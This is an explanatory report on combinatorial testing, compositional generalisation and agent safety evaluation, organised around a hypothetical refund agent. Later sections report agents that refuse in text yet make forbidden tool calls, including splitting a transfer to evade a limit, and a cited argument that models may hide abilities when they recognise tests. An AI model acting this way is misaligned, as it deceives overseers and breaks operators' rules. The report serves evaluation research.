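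A tester who starts from test 1 and changes one factor at a time needs 14 tests to try every level, and those tests cover only 80 of the 149 pairs. They miss every pair in which both factors differ from the benchmark, and the 30% failure rate in the first example came from such a pair.

Even the full array misses some three-way combinations. It contains Hindi with the refund tools (test 11), Hindi with more than ten turns (test 9) and the refund tools with more than ten turns (test 7), but no test has all three. The 16 tests contain at most 320 triples, so their three-way coverage is no more than 52%.

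The reduction in tests grows with the number of factors. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide for software testers, gives the example of 34 on-off settings, which have 17 billion configurations but need only 33 tests to cover every three-way combination. For n factors with v levels each, the number of tests needed to cover every t-way combination grows roughly in proportion to vᵗ log n, so adding factors requires few extra tests, but raising t requires many.

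### Evidence from ordinary software

A small covering array works well only if failures depend on few factors. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, checked this using 329 error reports from a large scientific data management system that NASA was developing. They counted how many conditions had to hold at once to trigger each failure. For example, if a microwave oven's controller fails when the power is on high and the timer is set to 20 minutes, the count is two. They compared the results with earlier studies of medical devices, a web browser and a web server, and the 2010 guide added two more kinds of software. The table gives the percentage of failures that a given number of factors, or fewer, could trigger.

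| Software | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| NASA data system | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Web browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Web server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | 100 |

Two-way tests would have caught between 53% and 97% of these failures, and no failure depended on more than six factors. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls this pattern the interaction rule and describes testing all four-way to six-way combinations as, "within reason", "effectively exhaustive".

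The data have some weaknesses. Researchers had planted the faults in the collision-avoidance software, and only 109 of the 342 medical recalls contained enough detail to count the conditions. More fundamentally, an error database contains only the failures that somebody found, so it may be missing a failure that needs seven conditions. The 2004 paper also limits its claim to software whose variables have few distinct values and whose behaviour doesn't depend on complex sequences of events, so that claim doesn't cover an agent in a forty-message conversation.

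The guide suggests that the rule holds because programs choose what to do at branching points, such as "if the pressure is below 10 and the volume is above 300", and most branching points involve few variables. Among 7,685 branching points in aircraft software, 74% depended on one variable and 94% on at most two. A language model's answers come from billions of learned numbers acting on the whole input, not from conditions that someone wrote. This explanation therefore doesn't carry over to learned systems, although the rule might still hold for them.

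### Joint changes to pictures and questions

*M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) tested four open models that answer questions about pictures. Wan and Wang altered the pictures in five ways (blur, noise, compression, brightness and contrast) and the questions in five (typos, neighbouring-key errors, letters misread as a text scanner might misread them, changes to spacing and punctuation, and changes to capitals), each at four strengths. Each question therefore had 441 versions: one clean, 20 with only the picture altered, 20 with only the wording altered, and 400 with both altered. The models answered every version of 1,500 questions, giving 2.6 million answers in total. Because Wan and Wang had run every combination, they could check what any smaller test suite would have missed.

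Qwen2.5-VL answered 540 questions correctly in the clean version and in all 40 versions with a single change. It got 155 of these (29%) wrong in at least one of the 400 versions that combined changes. The newer Qwen3-VL got 170 of its 658 such questions (26%) wrong. On one question, Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered "Black" when given either a slightly blurred picture or a slightly garbled question, but answered "Brown" when given both.

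The 29% is the share of those 540 questions whose joint versions Qwen2.5-VL answered wrongly at least once in 400 attempts. Only about 0.5% of its answers to the joint versions were wrong. These errors were concentrated on 155 questions, with about seven errors each. If they had fallen at random, about 87% of the questions would have had at least one. The share of vulnerable questions also depends on how many combinations the testers try. With three kinds of alteration on each side instead of five, it was about 16% for Qwen2.5-VL.

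Chance and grading errors explain only a small part of the result. Wan and Wang reran every joint failure of the two Qwen models, and about 90% failed again. Fewer than 1% of similar cases that had passed the first time failed when rerun. They also reviewed 71 failures from questions that had failed only once, where a single grading error would matter most, and confirmed 57 of them.

The average scores from the same experiment show almost no interaction. Qwen2.5-VL answered 71.47% of clean questions correctly and 69.38% of those with one change, a loss of 2.09 points. If the losses from the two sides simply added, accuracy with both changes would be 67.29%, and the measured figure was 67.28%. The same calculation comes within a tenth of a point for the other three models. An average can hide interactions because two effects offset each other. A question that already fails because of the blur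 can't fail again when a typo is added, which keeps joint failures below the sum of the separate ones. Questions that fail only when both changes are present raise the total.

Passing the tests at the highest strengths didn't guarantee that a question would pass the others either. Of the questions that passed all 25 joint tests with both alterations at full strength, 14% failed at least one other test for Qwen2.5-VL and 11% did for Qwen3-VL. More than half of that 14% failed when the picture was altered at full strength and the wording at one step below. A stronger alteration may put typos on different letters, so it doesn't always include the changes made by a weaker one.

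Wan and Wang also compared ways of choosing 25 joint tests per question. Each percentage is the share of vulnerable questions that a method found.

| Choice of tests | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 43% | 44% |
| Two-way covering array, average of 64 | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest alterations first | 65% | 68% |
| Combinations that most often broke other models | 80% | 80% |

The covering arrays found more vulnerable questions than random choice, by about ten points, but even the best of the 64 arrays found fewer than the simple rule of testing the strongest alterations first. Each test in the arrays combined four factors, namely the kind and strength of the alteration to the picture and the kind and strength of the alteration to the wording. Many failures occurred only with a particular combination of all four, which a two-way array isn't guaranteed to include.

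Testers could instead treat the 20 picture alterations as levels of one factor and the 20 wording alterations as levels of another. Every failure would then involve at most two factors, but two-way coverage would take all 400 tests. The number of factors behind a failure therefore depends partly on how testers divide the situation into factors, so the interaction rule has no definite meaning for a learned system until they have done so.

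The best method used results from other models on other pictures. Collecting such results from scratch takes 327,000 to 420,000 model calls in Wan and Wang's accounts, but a developer who has tested earlier models already has them. The four models are small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and the shares of vulnerable questions may differ in larger ones. The method also relies on the assumption that new models fail where old ones did, which was true for academic questions in Blandfort and Pawar's data but not for agents that follow company policies.

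### Predicting combinations from pairs

Testers could also run the small combinations and calculate the accuracy for larger ones. *TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva and colleagues, 2026) starts from a rule for changes that act independently. If a model is right 90% of the time under one change and 80% under another, it should be right 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the time under both. A third change with 70% accuracy brings the prediction to about 50%. If the measured pairs fit the rule, testers can calculate the accuracy for triples without running them.

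This rule multiplies success rates, whereas the 4% prediction for the refund agent came from multiplying failure rates. When failures are rare, multiplying success rates is nearly the same as adding failure rates. For the refund agent, the rule predicts a 3.0% failure rate when the 1% baseline is counted only once.

Real changes often interact, so TestifAI doesn't rely on the rule. It runs every test with up to two changes and trains a statistical model on the results to predict those of the remaining tests. Arif and colleagues tried it on five tasks, including recognising handwritten digits and traffic signs, and judging whether two questions mean the same thing. Three kinds of change at six levels each (including "no change") give 216 possible tests. TestifAI ran 91 of them and predicted the results of the 125 that combine all three changes.

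More than 90% of the predicted accuracies were within 10 percentage points of the truth, although this count includes the 91 tests that the predictor was trained on. For average accuracy over the 27 tests with the most severe triple combinations, none of which the predictor was trained on, the largest error was about 11 points. The method reduced the number of model runs by 58%, and by up to 83% on one task when it also stopped each test once the result had settled.

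The same approach would require 83 tests for the refund agent: the ordinary benchmark, 13 tests with one change and 69 with two. That is five times as many as the covering array, but the results are easier to interpret. If a test with two changes fails, the testers can compare it directly with the two tests that make each of those changes alone. A failure in the array is harder to trace because any of the test's 15 pairs, or some larger combination, could have caused it.

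Arif and colleagues found that average accuracy under three or four changes can be predicted fairly well from results for pairs of changes. This is compatible with Wan and Wang's result, because the effects in their experiment also added up on average, and the unexpected results were on individual questions. A developer can use such predictions to estimate how much bad weather will reduce a traffic-sign reader's accuracy, but they are too coarse for a shop that needs to know whether forbidden refunds happen 1% or 4% of the time. TestifAI would also miss a sudden jump that occurs only when three changes are combined, so Arif and colleagues recommend testing a few triples where testers suspect one. All five tasks used classifiers, which choose from a fixed set of labels, so the method is untested on agents that take many steps.

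### What full coverage leaves out

A coverage figure refers only to the factors on the list. The refund agent's list doesn't include the refund amount, so the 16 tests would reach 100% two-way coverage even if the agent mishandled every refund above 80.

Cody and colleagues ran into this problem with handwritten digits. They trained a classifier on upright digits, tested it on rotated ones, and described each image by four factors: the digit, whether it has a closed loop, how much ink it has, and its region on a map of visual similarity that a second network produced. They checked whether every pair of factor levels in a rotated image had also occurred among the upright ones. For images rotated by 30 degrees, the classifier was right on 76% of those with only familiar pairs and 51% of those with at least one new pair, so coverage helped to identify difficult images. But when they left out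 the map, coverage no longer correlated with errors, because rotation hardly changes the other three factors. They could choose a suitable factor because they knew that rotation was the problem, whereas a shop usually doesn't know in advance what its problem will be.

Dividing a factor into levels raises a similar difficulty. The refund agent's top level for conversation length includes both 11-message and 200-message conversations. Kuhn and colleagues recommend dividing a continuous variable into classes of values that the software handles alike. An engineer can often find the boundaries in a program's specification, but testers of a language model have to guess where its behaviour changes or run extra tests to find out.

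Coverage tells us even less when outputs are random. A pair that causes a failure 30% of the time will pass a single trial 70% of the time, so each row of the array needs repeated runs. Covering a combination also means only that it was tried, and the system may still fail on it. Among the digits rotated by 45 degrees, the classifier correctly identified only 49% of the images whose pairs were all familiar.

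These objections are reasons not to treat high coverage as proof of safety, but coverage is still useful for finding gaps. If no test has ever combined Hindi with the payment tool, anyone can see that the gap matters without a theory of how models fail. In ordinary software, test suites with higher coverage also tend to find more faults. Qin and colleagues compared 295,624 test suites on eight open-source projects and found that the share of value combinations a suite covers is a valid predictor of how well it detects faults.

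### Coverage inside the model

Some researchers measure coverage by what happens inside a neural network rather than by the conditions it is tested under. A network is made of many simple units called neurons, each of which outputs a number. Neuron coverage, which Pei and colleagues introduced in 2017 with a tool called DeepXplore, is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold at least once during a test. It is modeled on a common measure for ordinary programs, the share of lines of code that the tests have run. Later versions count combinations of neurons. These measures are appealing because testers don't have to choose any factors.

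The evidence that neuron coverage tracks defects is weak, at least for language models. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested several such measures on language models including BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMA. A measure that tracks defects should rise more when testers add inputs that cause errors than when they add inputs with harmless noise, but the difference was only 0.32%. Coverage rose mainly because the inputs were new, whether or not the model got them wrong. Using coverage to guide the search for inputs that fool the model produced slightly more of them. The gain is 4.56% in the paper's abstract but 3.35% in its introduction.

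The measures did better at showing how varied a test set is. They correctly reflected the spread of the inputs in 26 of 33 setups and the balance between categories in 30. Ren and colleagues conclude that the measures can serve as a complementary check, but recording so many neurons in a large model may not be worth the resources. A shop that uses a model over the internet couldn't compute the measures because it has no access to the neurons.

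Critics of coverage in deep learning had claimed that it doesn't correlate with errors on natural inputs. Cody and colleagues say that their results on rotated digits refute this claim. As the rotation increased from 0 to 90 degrees, accuracy fell from 99% to 17%, while the share of the upright digits' pairs that were missing from the rotated ones rose from 0 to 28%. The opposite measure, the share of the rotated digits' pairs that were missing from the upright ones, is the more natural warning sign because it counts what the classifier never saw in training. But it stayed between 5% and 10% at every angle from 15 degrees up, even as accuracy fell. Both measures also concern features of the images, not neurons, so even a firm correlation would not show that neuron coverage finds defects.

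## Compositional generalisation in language models

A shop can skip testing its agent on refunds in Hindi only if the agent's model generalises compositionally. Years before the first chatbots built on neural networks, researchers were studying whether such networks generalise this way.

In experiments on compositional generalisation, a combination counts as new if the model's training data contained all of its parts but not the combination itself. In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) add that, for a fair test, the parts should be about as common in training as in the test, so that only the way they combine is new.

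- **A new combination of known parts.** The agent has handled Hindi and refunds separately and now has to pay a refund in Hindi.
- **A longer combination.** The agent has handled requests for up to three refunds and receives a request for eight.
- **A new part.** The shop adds a store-credit tool, describes it in one sentence, and expects the agent to use it in every language and under every policy.

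Only a failure on the Hindi refund is clearly a failure to combine skills. An agent that fails on eight refunds may have lost count, and one that misuses store credit may have misunderstood the description.

### SCAN and the withheld verb

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) tested all three kinds with SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands in simplified English, each with one correct sequence of actions. One example is "jump opposite left after walk around left", where "after" means that the second half comes first. "Walk around left" means turning left and then walking, four times over, which makes eight actions. "Jump opposite left" means turning left twice and then jumping, which brings the total to 11.

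Lake and Baroni trained small networks from scratch on some of the commands and tested them on the rest. The table shows the best result for each way of splitting the commands.

| Withheld from training | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| All commands that need more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
| All longer commands containing "turn left" | 90.3% |
| All longer commands containing "jump" | 1.2% |

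In the last two cases, the training data still included "turn left" or "jump" as a command on its own. The results differ so much because the action of turning left also occurred in the answers to other commands, such as "walk left", while the action of jumping occurred only in the answer to "jump". When Lake and Baroni added eight longer commands with "jump" to the training data, accuracy on the remaining ones rose to 38.3%. With 32, it reached 88.4%.

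*Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) explains that the networks failed on "jump" because they never learned to represent the new verb like the verbs they already knew. That follow-up instead withheld new arrangements of familiar words, such as "jump around right", from training. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), the follow-up found considerably more evidence of systematic generalisation but still concluded that the networks did not learn compositionally.

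Even the successful networks made strange errors. In a typical run of the "turn left" experiment, one network carried out "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but failed on "jump right and turn left". All 45 of its errors were on commands that joined another command to "turn left" or "turn left thrice". A tester who checked only the harder command would have wrongly assumed that the network could carry out the easier one.

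In *Jump to better conclusions*, Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) argued that SCAN does not always capture the kind of generalisation it was designed to test. They reversed the task, so that a network had to work out the command from the actions, and found that models that did well on SCAN did not necessarily do well on the reversed task.

### Keeping the parts alike

Each SCAN test withholds one chosen thing, such as a verb or all long commands. Keysers and colleagues wanted a general measure of how new the combinations in a test are. They call the parts atoms and the ways of combining them compounds. Suppose the training questions are "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", and the test questions are "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?". Every atom occurs equally often in both sets, but the compounds differ.

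To measure the difference, let p be the share of an atom or compound in training and q its share in the test:

divergence = 1 − the sum, over all atoms or compounds, of p^α × q^(1−α).

The result is 0 when the shares match exactly and 1 when the two sets have nothing in common. Keysers and colleagues set α to 0.5 for atoms and 0.1 for compounds. The smaller value gives more weight to whether a compound occurred in training than to how often. For example, with α at 0.1, a compound that makes up 10% of the test set but 1% of the training set adds 79% as much to the sum as it would if the shares matched. With α at 0.5, it would add 32% as much.

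They applied this to CFQ, a set of 239,357 questions, mostly about films and the people who make them, for a network to translate into database queries. Three kinds of network trained on about 96,000 questions got 97% to 99% right when the researchers split the questions into training and test sets at random. Accuracy fell to between 15% and 19% when the two sets had similar atoms but compounds that differed as much as possible. Between these extremes, accuracy declined steadily as compound divergence rose. Compound divergence explained 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 11% to 22% for differences in length.

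Those networks were trained from scratch on a single task, so their scores are now only of historical interest. The test design is still useful because it separates unfamiliar combinations from unfamiliar parts. But it is hard to apply to commercial language models because outsiders rarely know what was in their training data.

### Skill-Mix and the argument from counting

*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to test models on new combinations of skills without seeing their training data. The tester repeatedly picks k skills at random from a list of N, which includes skills such as using hyperbole, and asks the model for a text that shows all k. The number of possible sets grows roughly like N^k. A list of 100 skills gives 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and about 75 million sets of five, so even a huge training set may contain only a small share of these combinations.

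Suppose that a model's training data contain examples of 10 million of the 75 million sets of five, or about 13%. If the model could only repeat combinations from its training, it would succeed on at most 13% of randomly chosen sets. If it succeeds on 40%, it must also succeed on at least about 31% of the sets it has never seen. A single success would not show that the model can handle unseen sets, because that set might be among the 10 million, so the test needs many randomly chosen sets.

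The argument also assumes that the training data lack most of the combinations and that the skills are distinct. Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) support the first assumption in *Towards Compositional Generalization of LLMs via Skill Taxonomy Guided Data Synthesis*, where they argue that single skills are abundant in training text but most complex combinations are rare. The second assumption matters because, if most texts that use one skill also use another, a set of five may contain only three or four distinct skills. The scorer must also recognise each skill reliably, or a model could pass by writing text that only appears to use them.

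Even if all these assumptions hold, a new set of skills may differ only slightly from sets in the training data. If the training data contain a random tenth of all sets of four skills, about 41% of the sets of five include at least one of those sets of four, and in those cases the model only has to add one skill. A text can also show five skills one after another without integrating them. And if a model fails, testers can't attribute the failure to the combination until they have checked that the model can use each skill alone.

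Skill-Mix therefore gives good evidence that a model can go beyond the combinations it has seen, but a high score for writing doesn't show that the model can use a payment tool when working in Hindi. A shop also needs to know how often a combination succeeds, which requires a prediction to compare with the result.

### What success on single steps predicts

Suppose a task has five steps, and a model succeeds at each step 95% of the time when testers try that step alone. If failures at different steps are independent, the model should complete the whole task about 77% of the time (0.95⁵).

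When a task has five steps that each succeed on 95% of requests, the completion rate depends on how much their failures overlap. If all five steps fail on the same 5% of requests, the model completes the task 95% of the time. If no request causes more than one step to fail, the failures add up to 25% and the model completes the task 75% of the time. The true rate lies between 75% and 95%, provided that each step is as reliable within the task as it was alone and any failed step ruins the result. Independent failures would give a rate of about 77%, near the bottom of this range.

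A result clearly above 77% suggests that failures cluster on certain requests, which an operator may be able to identify and pass to a person. A result above 95% means that the model corrected some of its mistakes later or that the task didn't need every step. A result below 75% is too low to be explained by how the failures overlap, so either some step works less well in combination (an interaction) or the task includes something that nobody tested separately, such as noticing that a second step is necessary.

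Small errors in the measured success rate of each step lead to much larger errors in the predicted success rate for the whole task. For a five-step task, the prediction is 70% if each step succeeds 93% of the time and 86% if each succeeds 97% of the time. With only 100 trials per step, testers can't reliably distinguish 93% from 97%, so a 70% success rate on the whole task would not show that the model is bad at combining steps.

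The baseline of multiplying step accuracies can fail on mathematics problems. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested four leading models of early 2025 on increasingly hard problems, and accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Longer solutions offer more chances for error, so they checked whether accumulated errors explained the fall by examining DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers to questions about the rank of a matrix, which a long routine calculation can settle. From the easiest level to the seventh, the share of the model's reasoning spent on calculation fell from about 65% to under 40%, while the share spent guessing the answer rose. The calculations it did carry out became more accurate, so multiplying step accuracies would have missed the main problem, which was that the model stopped doing the steps. The percentages are approximate because another model, o4-mini, labelled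 the reasoning.

On one type of problem, the models found no correct answer at the sixth level even with 32 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, at least one of the 32 would succeed about 97% of the time.

### Mathematics problems that need two skills

*OMEGA* also tests composition directly. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 problems at a time using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. For each pair of skills, every training problem required only one of the two, while the test problems required both.

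For example, one training problem is to find the greatest common divisor of 21385 and 2961, which is 329. Another is to find the roots of a polynomial, the values of x that make it zero. The test problem is to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials, x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. These factor into (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and (x² + 1)(x² − 4), so the answer is x² + 1.

Training greatly improved many of the single skills. For example, accuracy on problems about rotating polygons rose from 13% by nearly 70 percentage points. For most pairs of skills, accuracy on the combined problems rose by about six points at most, and it did not rise at all for common factors with polynomial roots. The two best pairs gained 7.5 and 15 points. Replacing one skill in those pairs with a similar one made the gain much smaller, and replacing both often removed or reversed it.

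These results are evidence against the idea that a model trained on two skills will combine them automatically, but they do not apply directly to the refund agent. Sun and colleagues deliberately chose problems that a model can't solve by applying one skill and then the other. Finding a common divisor of polynomials is arguably a new skill, because it requires seeing that polynomials have factors much as whole numbers do. Paying a refund requested in Hindi may require only understanding the request and then using the tool as usual.

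The model was also far from perfect on the single skills. With 69% accuracy on each of two independent skills, a model would be expected to score only 48% on their combination. Accuracy on one skill, matching patterns of letters, rose only from 6% to 22%, so a low score on a combination that included it would be weak evidence about the model's ability to combine skills. The gains alone therefore don't show how far the model fell below the accuracy expected from its single skills.

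### When examples of single skills hurt

Models can also learn skills from examples in a prompt, without further training. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 12 open models could combine skills learned this way. In one task, an asterisk before two words means "give the opposites", and a hash sign after them means "swap the order". The correct response to "\* Rich Humble #" is "Proud Poor". The models could already produce opposites, but they had to learn from the prompt what the two symbols meant.

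The prompts mixed examples of each simple task with examples of the combined task, in random order. More examples of the combined task raised accuracy on it, but more examples of the simple tasks usually lowered it. Increasing the number of examples of each simple task from two to 30 lowered Llama-13B's average accuracy across nine combined tasks by 7.5 percentage points.

The wrong answers suggest a reason, because models often carried out only one of the two operations, such as giving the opposites without swapping them. As Liu and colleagues added examples of one simple task, the models became more likely to perform just that task. The symbols mattered more than the words around them, since adding simple examples made little difference when the combined examples used different symbols from the simple ones.

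Writing out the intermediate steps in the combined examples did not reliably help, because models could still match a simple example to the wrong step. Accuracy improved when Liu and colleagues rewrote each simple example as a combined one with a step marked as missing, which showed where the simple example belonged. Part of the difficulty was evidently recognising how the skills fitted together.

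Most of the 12 models are from older generations, and invented symbols are harder to interpret than ordinary instructions. Still, the result is a reason to test a shop's finished prompt as a whole. Adding 20 examples of conversations in Hindi and 20 of refunds in English might improve each skill separately but make the model worse at handling refunds in Hindi.

### Whether training can teach composition

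Language models often write out intermediate steps before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. In *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training*, Yao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether training a model on such steps helps it combine facts. They invented 2,000 entities and 200 relations and trained a small model from scratch on facts that link two entities, like "the capital of the United States is Washington". The model also had to answer questions that link two facts, like "who is the mayor of the capital of the United States?"

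The researchers tested the model on questions that combine facts it had seen only separately in training. A model trained only on final answers never learned to answer these questions, even after millions of training steps. Accuracy rose sharply when training also included the intermediate entity (the capital, in the example). Once the model has written that entity down, the second half of the question resembles a single fact from training. Otherwise, the model has to do both look-ups before writing a word, which it had learned to do only for familiar combinations. The method still worked with some errors in the second step of the training examples, but errors in both steps did much more damage.

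A model trained to write out its reasoning on simple tasks may still fail when those tasks are combined. In *Learning Composable Chains-of-Thought*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on worked solutions to simple tasks, such as finding the next letter of the alphabet and multiplying a letter's numerical code. The model scored 3.6% on these two tasks combined. They then put random letters in front of some of the worked solutions during training, so that the model learned to begin its reasoning after other text. Its score rose to 96.3%, although it still saw no combined examples.

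The low score therefore came mostly from how the model used its skills. Yin and colleagues observed that models trained in the standard way typically reproduce one learned pattern of reasoning and then stop. Their method also gave the model a cue to continue and assumed a known number of steps, which a real customer's request doesn't provide.

The benefit varied widely between combinations. On the other two pairs of letter tasks, the same change raised scores only from 60.9% to 63.3% and from 72.1% to 74.3%. In a variant that trained a separate model on each task and then merged the models, the change lowered one score from 54.8% to 19.2%.

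Direct training on combinations is a simpler option. When Wei and colleagues added 500 instructions that each needed two skills to a training set of 4,000 single-skill instructions, the score on WildBench, a benchmark of complex requests, rose from −22.75 to 23.91. Their full method added much less to models that had already learned to follow instructions, raising Llama-3-8B's score from 34.2 to 36.3 and Qwen-2.5-7B's from 45.4 to 45.7. WildBench doesn't separate new combinations from familiar ones, so the gains may partly reflect better instruction-following in general.

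These studies suggest that training can teach composition but often doesn't do so by itself. They don't settle what reinforcement learning can achieve. Sun and colleagues found small gains for one 7-billion-parameter model and reported the same pattern for a related one, while Yao and colleagues left reinforcement learning for later work.

None of these experiments establishes a limit for the leading models of 2026, which are much more capable than the models they tested. Such limits can become outdated quickly. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reports that mathematicians expected the FrontierMath benchmark to "resist AIs for several years" at a time when models could solve less than 2% of it. OpenAI's o3 scored 25.2% a few months later, and newer models have scored much higher.

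### Dangerous capabilities that matter jointly

Composition also matters for safety testing, because Grey and Segerie argue that capabilities that look manageable when measured separately can create a new risk together. Their example combines deception with situational awareness, a model's knowledge of its own circumstances. A model that can recognise a test and deceive its testers might hide a dangerous ability during evaluation and use it after release. Grey and Segerie make this argument in the introduction to a literature review, which includes no experiment measuring how often this happens. They do cite research in which people made models underperform on tests of dangerous capabilities without lowering their scores on general benchmarks.

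Under the independence baseline, a model that succeeds half the time at each step of a five-step attack completes the whole attack only about 3% of the time. But an attacker may be able to retry failed steps. With three independent attempts at each step, the success rate rises to 51%, provided the attacker can tell when a step has failed and failure has no serious consequences. Low single-step scores therefore don't rule out a dangerous success rate on the full attack.

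Grey and Segerie's example is more troubling because the combination also affects the tests. If a model hides an ability whenever it recognises an evaluation, its low score doesn't measure that ability, and multiplying that score by others carries the error into the combined estimate. Testing the combined task directly would not solve the problem if the model recognised that test too.

The number of combinations also grows quickly. Ten capabilities form 45 pairs and 120 triples, and a list of capabilities may omit the one that matters. Testers can start with complete tasks that would cause serious harm, then work out which capabilities each task needs. They should also examine any capability that could make other test results unreliable.

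A model's failure at a combined task is weak evidence of safety if the model can perform the parts. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, a small change to the training examples raised the success rate from 3.6% to 96.3%. Someone with access to a dangerous model might be able to make a similar change, or supply the missing connection in a prompt. Testers looking for dangerous combinations therefore need to give the model the same help.

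## How behaviour changes when a model has tools

Before giving an agent access to payments, a shop might check how often the underlying model refuses dishonest requests in chat. That refusal rate is useful only if a model that refuses a request in words also refrains from carrying it out with its tools. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) cites a survey of 210 safety benchmarks, the great majority of which assess only text. The survey found none that scored a model's refusals and tool calls together.

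Researchers can test whether tools change a model's behaviour with a matched design, in which they give the model the same request with and without tools and keep other conditions the same. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, used a simulated bank that limited each transfer to $1,000 and banned splitting larger payments to get round the limit. One prompt asked for a $2,000 transfer as an internal correction. The model refused in chat, citing the limit, but made two $1,000 transfers when it had a transfer tool.

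With tools, Llama 3.1 70B broke or tried to break the rules in 85% of runs where the prompt presented a transfer as an internal adjustment, and Mistral 7B did so in 76%. Without tools, Llama's answers never broke the rules. Mistral's did in up to 18% of runs, depending on the type of prompt, although the paper's abstract reports perfect compliance in chat for both models.

Payment software that rejects every refund above 100 would not stop the split transfer, because an agent could still pay 200 in two steps. The shop also needs to limit the total refunded for each order.

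### Two measures of the gap between words and actions

Cartagena and Teixeira look for a contradiction within a single run. They count a run as a GAP if the model's last message refuses the request and reveals no private data, but the model also attempted at least one forbidden tool call. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, compare two runs of the same request, one in chat and one with tools:

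conditioned divergence = (requests refused in chat that lead to an unsafe call with tools) ÷ (all requests refused in chat).

Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests in chat and refuses 80 of them. With tools, it makes an unsafe call on 20 of the 80 requests it refused in chat and on 10 of the 20 it didn't. Its conditioned divergence is 20 out of 80, or 25%. If it ends six of the 30 unsafe runs by writing a refusal, its GAP rate is six out of 100, or 6%.

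An unsafe model can score zero on either the GAP rate or conditioned divergence. A model that carries out every harmful request and never refuses has a GAP rate of zero, because its actions never contradict a refusal. If a model refuses only five of the 100 requests in chat and makes no unsafe call on those five with tools, its conditioned divergence is zero whatever it does with the other 95. Readers therefore also need to know how often the model attempts forbidden calls overall.

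### Results from six frontier models

Cartagena and Teixeira tested six frontier models in February 2026, using simulated tools in six fields, including finance, pharmaceuticals and law. They scored 13,533 runs with harmful requests and 3,887 with legitimate ones. Most of the harmful requests included a jailbreak, wording meant to get round a model's safety training. The standing instructions were neutral, included a reminder to check that each action was authorised, or encouraged proactive tool use. The table gives percentages of the runs with harmful requests.

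| Model | Forbidden call: neutral | Forbidden call: reminder | Forbidden call: encouraged | GAP: neutral | GAP: reminder | GAP: encouraged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 5 | 26 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 69 | 27 | 84 | 21 | 7 | 28 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 67 | 43 | 76 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 79 | 62 | 50 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 70 | 36 | 75 | 8 | 6 | 9 |
| GLM-4.7 | 77 | 40 | 85 | 7 | 4 | 8 |

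Claude with the reminder and DeepSeek with the encouragement both had a GAP rate of 1%, but Claude attempted a forbidden call in 5% of runs and DeepSeek in 50%.

Some models often refuse a request in text but still attempt the forbidden tool call. When the instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in 266 runs and attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them (79%), compared with 7% for Claude. The reminder reduced this share to between 1% for Claude and 31% for DeepSeek, but across the six models there were still 219 runs with both a refusal and a forbidden call. An operator who monitored only the text would have counted all 219 as successful refusals.

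Some of these runs are less alarming than they sound. Only the last message counts as the model's text, so a model may have looked up restricted records, recognised that they were sensitive, and then declined to share them. Cartagena and Teixeira still count this as a failure because the query has already reached the database. The shop has reason to treat the cases differently, since an agent that reads a stranger's order without revealing the details does less damage than one that pays a refund and then writes that it can't.

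They also caution against giving Claude too much credit, concluding that its advantage comes mainly from avoiding tools. Claude made no tool call in 74% of its runs under neutral instructions. Among runs with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. Their conclusion seems harsh, because a model should make no call when a request is harmful. Avoiding tools would be a weakness only if the model also did so when the request was legitimate. Gupta and colleagues found this weakness in Command R7B, which called a tool on 11% of harmful requests but also on only 40% of benign ones, compared with 83% for Llama-3.1-70B.

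In some runs, separate software blocked the forbidden calls. Less private data then appeared in the models' answers, but the models attempted forbidden calls about as often as they did without blocking, although the experiment could have missed a change of less than about 10 percentage points. An operator who counts only completed violations will therefore underestimate how often an agent attempts them.

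### How much a refusal in chat predicts

Gupta and colleagues wrote 384 harmful requests and 384 benign ones about finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request had three versions, one for chat, one with tools, and one with tools and added pressure on the model, making 2,304 prompts. They tested five open models. In the table, the third column is the conditioned divergence without added pressure, and the last column is derived from the other figures they report.

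| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call, if refused in chat | Unsafe call, if not refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

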